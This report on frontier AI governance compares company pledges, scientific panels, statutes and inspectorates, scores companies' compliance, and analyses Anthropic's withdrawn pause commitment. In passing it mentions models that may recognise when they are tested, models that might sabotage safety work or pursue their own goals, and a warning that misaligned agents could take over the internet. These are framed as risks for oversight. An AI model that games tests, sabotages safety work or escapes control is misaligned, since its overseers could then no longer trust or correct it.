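# Company self-regulation or independent international oversight of frontier AI, and the example of climate-science assessment

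## What self-regulation, scientific assessment and oversight each do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies make these models and largely write their own rules for testing and releasing them. Governments, researchers and, lately, the companies' own chief executives have proposed other arrangements, including binding law, an international body with a right to inspect, and an international scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. All of these arrangements raise two questions that are easily confused: who should judge whether a frontier model is safe enough, and who can act on that judgement?

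Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released its model Fable 5 after weeks of testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. It judged the safeguards stronger than those of any model released before. On 12 June 2026 a US export control order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The letter gave no specifics of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic had looked at and considered minor. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called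 the order unprecedented. The government did not publish it, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), from the lawyers' forum Just Security.

Fortune (2026) reported that access came back about two weeks later, after talks between the company and the government. The company had made a judgment and the government had acted, but nobody outside the two could assess the government's evidence. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

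### Who builds frontier models

Frontier AI has no fixed minimum size or cost, because the frontier moves as the technology advances. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines it by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. Its definition is wider than the usual one because it includes leading models for specialised fields and the agents and robots that run on them.

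Very few organisations work at the frontier of AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 (the UN panel), reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of these models. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, against 15% for China. "Notable" covers more than the frontier, where the panel counts only a handful of actors, so these figures if anything understate the concentration. Private firms, most of them in two countries, therefore decide what data to train on, which safeguards to use and when to release models.

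### Four tasks

Governing frontier AI involves four tasks. The first is finding out what the models can do, which harms are likely, and which safeguards work. The next three are setting rules, checking whether developers comply, and enforcing the rules when they do not, for instance by fining a company or stopping a release.

The separation follows, with one change, a scheme in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper lists eight functions that international bodies might perform, including building consensus on risks, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It assigns consensus-building to a commission of experts similar to the IPCC, and standards and monitoring to a different organisation, closer to the agencies that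 deal with civil aviation and nuclear material.

The change concerns enforcement, which their list does not include separately. The methods they discuss are mostly indirect. States might refuse AI imports from countries that the organisation has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Or states might make access to computing resources depend on taking part.

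Four kinds of institution compete for these tasks, and each needs a definition:

- **Self-regulation** consists of rules that firms write, apply and enforce on themselves, singly or through an industry body. Its usual form in AI is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and that the company can withdraw.
- **Scientific assessment** is an organised expert review of existing research that tells governments what is known, disputed and unknown.
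- **A statute** is binding law, which holds within one jurisdiction.
- **An inspectorate** is a body with a legal right to enter, test or demand records, and to report violations.

Oversight means the power to examine a developer's conduct and require change, though writers on AI use the word loosely. Assessment alone does not include this power. An inspectorate can examine a developer's conduct, but it usually needs a statute or treaty to require change.

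| Task | Company pledge | Scientific panel | Statute | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is true | Only through the company's own tests | Yes, by reviewing existing research | Indirectly, by making developers disclose | Yes, about the developers and models it examines |
| Setting rules | Yes, for that company, which can change them | No | Yes, within one jurisdiction | Usually not; it applies rules that others set |
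| Checking compliance | Only by the company or an auditor it picks | No | Only if the law gives an authority that job | Yes |
| Enforcing | No | No | Yes, through regulators and courts | In part; it reports violations to those who can punish them |

Voluntary commitments and a scientific body are therefore different kinds of things, and a country could have an excellent panel without having any rules. The UN panel has a mandate to be policy-relevant without being policy-prescriptive, and it has no power over any company. When it released its first findings on 1 July 2026, the UN Secretary-General told reporters that the science was here and that what to do with it was "now up to all of us" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

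A company pledge, by contrast, contains rules, sometimes detailed ones, but produces no independent evidence about whether the rules are adequate or whether the company keeps them. The UN panel found that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, but the developers define those thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. This remains true when a government endorses the pledge. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

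Most governments are also weakest at checking. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

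The heads of the three leading US developers now accept that outsiders should do some of the testing. They disagree about who should have the last word, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) set out in July:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, able to block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).
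- Sam Altman of OpenAI looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and would have a US-led forum certify countries as well as companies.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by 2 December the three companies were pleading for strict limits on the same day. Hassabis's plan combines columns of the table. It would begin close to the pledge, with an outside tester added, and could end close to the inspectorate.

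### Why good intentions may not be enough

In a collective action problem, each party gains by not restraining itself, though all would be better off if everyone showed restraint. Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend three more months on safety tests. If only one waits, it may lose customers and staff to the other, so both release early, even if neither is reckless. Governments face the same problem. Ho and colleagues point out that they may undercut one another's rules, and that arguments about national competitiveness already weigh against regulation.

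Information asymmetry, where one party knows things that another needs and lacks, makes the problem harder because nobody can reward restraint that they cannot see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how a model did in internal tests. Outsiders often know none of this. Developers also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some disclosures are now mandatory, but the UN panel still concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". There is a precedent in the energy industry, where companies' own research gave them insights into climate impacts that they did not fully share with policymakers or the public, according to *The California Report on Frontier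 AI Policy* (2025).

This asymmetry hampers panels and statutes in different ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that a panel seeking scientific rigour relies on peer-reviewed research, which excludes the newest proprietary information. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, notes that bodies like the IPCC work mostly from public and academic research. The IPCC can therefore work within this limit, but in AI much of the relevant evidence is never published in a journal.

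*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that can arise when a law covers models that companies use in-house and do not release. To show that the law covers a developer, a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model and what the model can do. But the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the developer. A duty to register avoids this problem. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, while California's law has no equivalent and leaves regulators to find the covered developers.

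An inspectorate could in principle ask to see everything, which is why states resist having an international one. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

The UN panel also lists problems that developers share with everyone else: models that have memorised the answers to public tests, models that may recognise when they are being tested, and immature methods for evaluating agents that work for long stretches without supervision. Giving inspectors a right of entry would not by itself solve these problems, which need research, but a panel can at least tell governments how large the gaps in knowledge are.

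### The two positions

The case for leaving most of the judgement with developers is that they understand their models best and can change a safety policy in weeks, whereas legislatures take years. Amodei now favours binding rules, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he sets out the argument that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 risked imposing pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Defenders of self-regulation also argue that certification costs weigh most on start-ups and open-source developers, so safety rules could end up protecting the largest firms. Another worry is political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits, but he would build on companies' existing safety systems and keep the White House from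 controlling the regulator. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* opposes even a purely scientific body, and raises the prospect that a panel set up to evaluate AI could come to approve models before they reach the market.

Advocates of independent oversight argue that nobody should judge their own case, least of all under competitive pressure. Drug makers and aircraft builders submit to outside assessment, and these advocates think frontier developers should too. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that when a model behaves dangerously, the public should not have to hope that the company decides to disclose it. The article adds that insurers cannot easily price catastrophic AI risk without a trusted third party to evaluate it. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) stresses that developers'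 decisions need to serve the public interest. Some advocates consider national law only a start, because the firms, the models and the harms all cross borders and most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI. An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) therefore treats the UN panel as a first step and argues that the world should build stronger institutions before a catastrophe forces it to.

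## The White House and Seoul pledges and how far companies kept them

Outside researchers have most closely examined two sets of company pledges on frontier AI: the eight commitments made to the White House in July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight undertakings. According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), they would:

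1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
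5. mark AI-made audio and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The administration called the pledge "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

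The Seoul commitments went further on what a company should do when it cannot make a model safe enough. Sixteen organisations from six countries signed at first, including Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each was to publish this by the next summit, in France in February 2025, in a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards follow. "In the extreme", the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

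That last clause is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not in place. The promise is strong, but each company decides when it applies. Each sets its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company may also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons.

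### The case for voluntary measures

Supporters of self-regulation can point to 2023 as evidence that pledges come faster than laws. President Biden and Vice President Harris met four AI chief executives in May 2023 and had signed commitments from seven companies in July. Congress was still at an impasse over AI law in late September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

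The argument that developers understand their models best was also persuasive in 2023. The White House document described safety evaluation as an open scientific question, and nobody could have written a good statutory test for a capability that nobody yet knew how to measure. President Trump made the argument more bluntly in September 2026, telling reporters that it is very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex.

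Pledges can also cross borders more easily than laws. Companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China signed the Seoul text, though no single legislature governs them all. The White House had already consulted 20 other governments about its own set of commitments, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

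The argument that voluntary measures allow experiment is perhaps the best of the four. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, grant that such measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and aim for more than minimizing legal risk. Safety frameworks show how this can work. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, other companies copied and varied it, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built on the idea. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of a future federal system.

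Wang and colleagues also describe weaknesses in voluntary commitments. Nobody penalises a company that keeps only part of its promise, or none of it. Even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that requires suppliers and rivals to act too, because a pledge rarely changes a whole market. Signing can also persuade the public that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. Wang and colleagues add that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better for AI, since both are so new.

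### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether the signatories kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They gave one point if the documents showed that the company had done what it promised, and none otherwise. Two team members scored every pair separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

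The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Apple's low score is partly due to its later start, since it had signed only five months before the cut-off and every other company had signed at least 15 months before.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Its detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. By either count, most signatories had published nothing to show that they guard their weights as they had pledged.

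A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that the company left its weights unguarded. A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail to potential attackers, and the companies had not promised to publish this information. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on the same commitment, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security without revealing too much.

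The high scores, like the low ones, need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, the highest result, but half of them earned their points by not making audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the promise to "protect children" set no standard they could apply.

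The method gives its strongest evidence on commitment six, which was a promise to report publicly. Missing documents therefore come close to a broken promise, depending on which models the commitment covers. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The method does not show whether the pledge changed anything, because companies that already ran red teams would have scored well without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. MIT Technology Review had earlier questioned the first seven directly and found a similar pattern, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on information sharing and reporting.

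Companies were slow to let governments test their models, though this later improved. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the US government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements came nearly three years after the original promise, and after officials had grown much more worried about the models' capabilities.

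Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's actual business, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing. Recent pledges do not clearly follow this advice. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, so outsiders cannot compare companies' conduct with the text. The "morally binding" White House accord of September leaves oversight of the audits to the companies' own boards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and the Biden administration had called its own version a first step three years earlier. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that by 4 December several of the same companies had also agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles,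 which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research non-profit that tests frontier models and helped invent such frameworks.

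The 12 are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. All three Chinese signatories are among the six, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

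Twelve of the 20 companies published safety policies, more than cynics might have predicted. Not all of these can be credited to the Seoul summit, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it.

Some companies published a framework without fully including the most important Seoul promise, the commitment to pause. METR's 2025 comparison finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 documents and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had written both halves of the pause commitment into their policies.

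The wording of those policies is often loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what their staff do. But a company that adopted the best existing practices from its rivals would score 54%, so most companies could do far better without inventing new practices.

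Stelling and colleagues report two findings relevant to whether companies would keep a commitment to pause. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like stopping development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Some also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, although the Seoul text required them to publish their reasons for changes. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for developing a company's internal risk management than for holding it accountable from outside.

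### The Frontier Model Forum

Self-regulation can also work through an industry body that holds its members to common rules. Frontier AI has had one since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum identifies good safety practice, supports research, and helps companies, governments and academics share information. It does not lobby. Member companies fund it through fees and have representatives on its board.

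The Frontier Model Forum's power over companies lies almost entirely in deciding which ones to admit. Its *Membership* page requires an applicant to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, to acknowledge publicly that they pose risks, and to publish its guidelines for handling those risks. The applicant must also have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and pay towards the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria don't include inspections, fines or tests that a model must pass. The board consists of the companies it would have to discipline, so it seems unlikely to stop a member's release.

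The Forum's six members took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but it admits only companies that already have safety guidelines and reviews, so the gap may reflect which companies it admits more than what they learn as members.

Some members now want something stronger. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed the joint effort with other leading developers on 15 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to press reports cited in *Google, OpenAI,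 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The new authority is modeled on FINRA, as in Hassabis's proposal, but without government supervision. The companies initially wanted federal oversight, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers. Without government supervision or enforcement powers, the authority could write better rules than the Forum has and still depend on its members to follow them.

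### The AI Safety Index and the weakening of pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent check on the companies. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

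| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Own framework published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | No, though it signed at Seoul |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No; did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No; did not sign |
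| Mistral | F | F | F | No, though it signed at Seoul |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. Counting published documents can mislead. xAI published a framework and still failed overall, partly because no procedure connects its danger thresholds to its release decisions.

The institute that issued the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Two of the indicators are whether a company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can adapt and fit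 with their own safety controls, and that it is also a risk for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral's point about concentrated power is fair, but it does not explain why the company has not published the framework it promised.

The Index's most important finding concerns the companies' written policies, so it depends less on anyone's outlook. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Their frameworks were among the six that had contained both halves of the Seoul commitment, and the four companies include the three with the best grades. The reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

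Some of the new policies make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's revision, the best documented of the four, is one of the changes the institute wants reversed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But according to the institute, each would act only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

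## Anthropic's promise to pause and why it was withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause at the centre of its 2023 safety framework. It has kept every version of the framework online and explained its reasons at length, so outsiders can follow how it decided that it could not keep the promise on its own.

### The 2023 policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, required filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models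 that powerful.

The pause commitment followed from this design, because a model could reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. But the commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund describe in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now loosen its rules if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to regulate. Many people nevertheless thought the pause commitment was unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

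For two years the policy affected what the company built. Anthropic developed better filters to meet ASL-3 and put that level into effect in May 2025. It also disclosed that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. But Anthropic also loosened the rules. It lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six and dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance. In the month ASL-3 took effect, it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for all of these changes, and some were persuasive.

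### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic calls the second group "industry-wide recommendations" and does not promise to follow them on its own.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
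|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of the model makes catastrophe much more likely |
| Help expert teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument, but against well-resourced attackers |
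| Sabotage safety work, for instance inside an AI company | Report on the model's capabilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Replace or greatly speed up top research teams | Log and analyse all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security research | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the model itself |

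Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It also dropped its commitment to reach Level 4 on the research institute RAND's security scale, which means security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Level 4 is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later only a much higher threshold remained, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The timing looks bad, even though the practical loss may have been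 small because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

Williams and Freund also noted that radiological, nuclear and cyber risks had been dropped from the policy without explanation, though cyber had never been a formal category. By September, Amodei (2026) was warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet.

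Some commitments remain unconditional, although Anthropic's board can still change them. The company will keep its ASL-3 protections, a senior officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

Anthropic also still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for.

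In exchange, the company offered more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that covers its released models and any in-house models that pose significant extra risks, and explains its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend heavily on the argument that other developers create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April the company had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch its security research projects.

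Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and also leaves out so much that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether it does. In February none of the company's models required a review, but that may change. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's baseline is the previous year and the policy's is 2018–2024, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

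By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is not a promise to pause. Version 3.2 did more by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

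### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's first reason is that test results turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have also given unclear answers, and more powerful models are out by the time the studies finish. This is credible, and the UN panel describes similar weaknesses in testing. But the old policy could cope with ambiguity, since Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. The company could not use doubtful results to persuade other companies and governments to act.

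Williams and Freund report a better version of this argument. If a company must pay for costly safeguards, or stop, once it declares that a threshold has been crossed, it has a reason not to declare it. That is a good argument for letting somebody else decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but under version 3.0 Anthropic still decides.

The second reason was the political climate. Anthropic said that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction there. This was a fair description of early 2026, although the company also pointed to California, New York and the European Union, which had begun to require safety frameworks by law. Williams and Freund replied that a company with this complaint should campaign harder for regulation, and Amodei has since done so. But if politics had been the main obstacle, the company's view of pausing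 should have softened as the politics changed, and on 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called pausing "infeasible and undesirable". His grounds were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible.

Thirdly, Anthropic argued that no firm could achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that Level 5 security, meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations, is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. This is convincing for Level 5, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to meet Level 4, and the RAND quotation does not show that Level 4 is out of reach. Difficulty alone is also not an argument against a pause commitment, which exists for the case where a company cannot build the safeguards in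 time.

Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing the promise was that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows why competition is hard to escape. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. The payoffs are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

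| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that continues, continuing alone brings 2 instead of 4, and continuing together brings 0 instead of 2. Pausing is then better whether the rival pauses (3 against 2) or continues (1 against 0). Any penalty above 1 would be enough, since a developer never gains more than 1 by continuing.

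Without a regulator, A could promise to pause for exactly as long as B does. If A can see what B is doing, B can either pause with A for a payoff of 3 or continue with A for a payoff of 2, so it pauses. If A cannot see what B is doing, B can announce a pause, train in secret and get 4. Let *p* be the chance that A finds out in time to resume its own work. Cheating then earns B an average of 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 it gets from pausing only if *p* is greater than one half. A has the same temptation to cheat, so B needs to be able to monitor A equally well.

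Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about every relevant developer, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This access gives rivals more reason to trust Anthropic, but it doesn't help Anthropic check what its rivals are doing.

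The game also assumes that payoffs are fixed, whereas Williams and Freund think that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act. Its players care only about themselves, while Anthropic claims that even a company concerned only with the world's safety should keep going. Whether that claim is right depends on how much safer Anthropic is than whoever would take its place, which nobody has measured.

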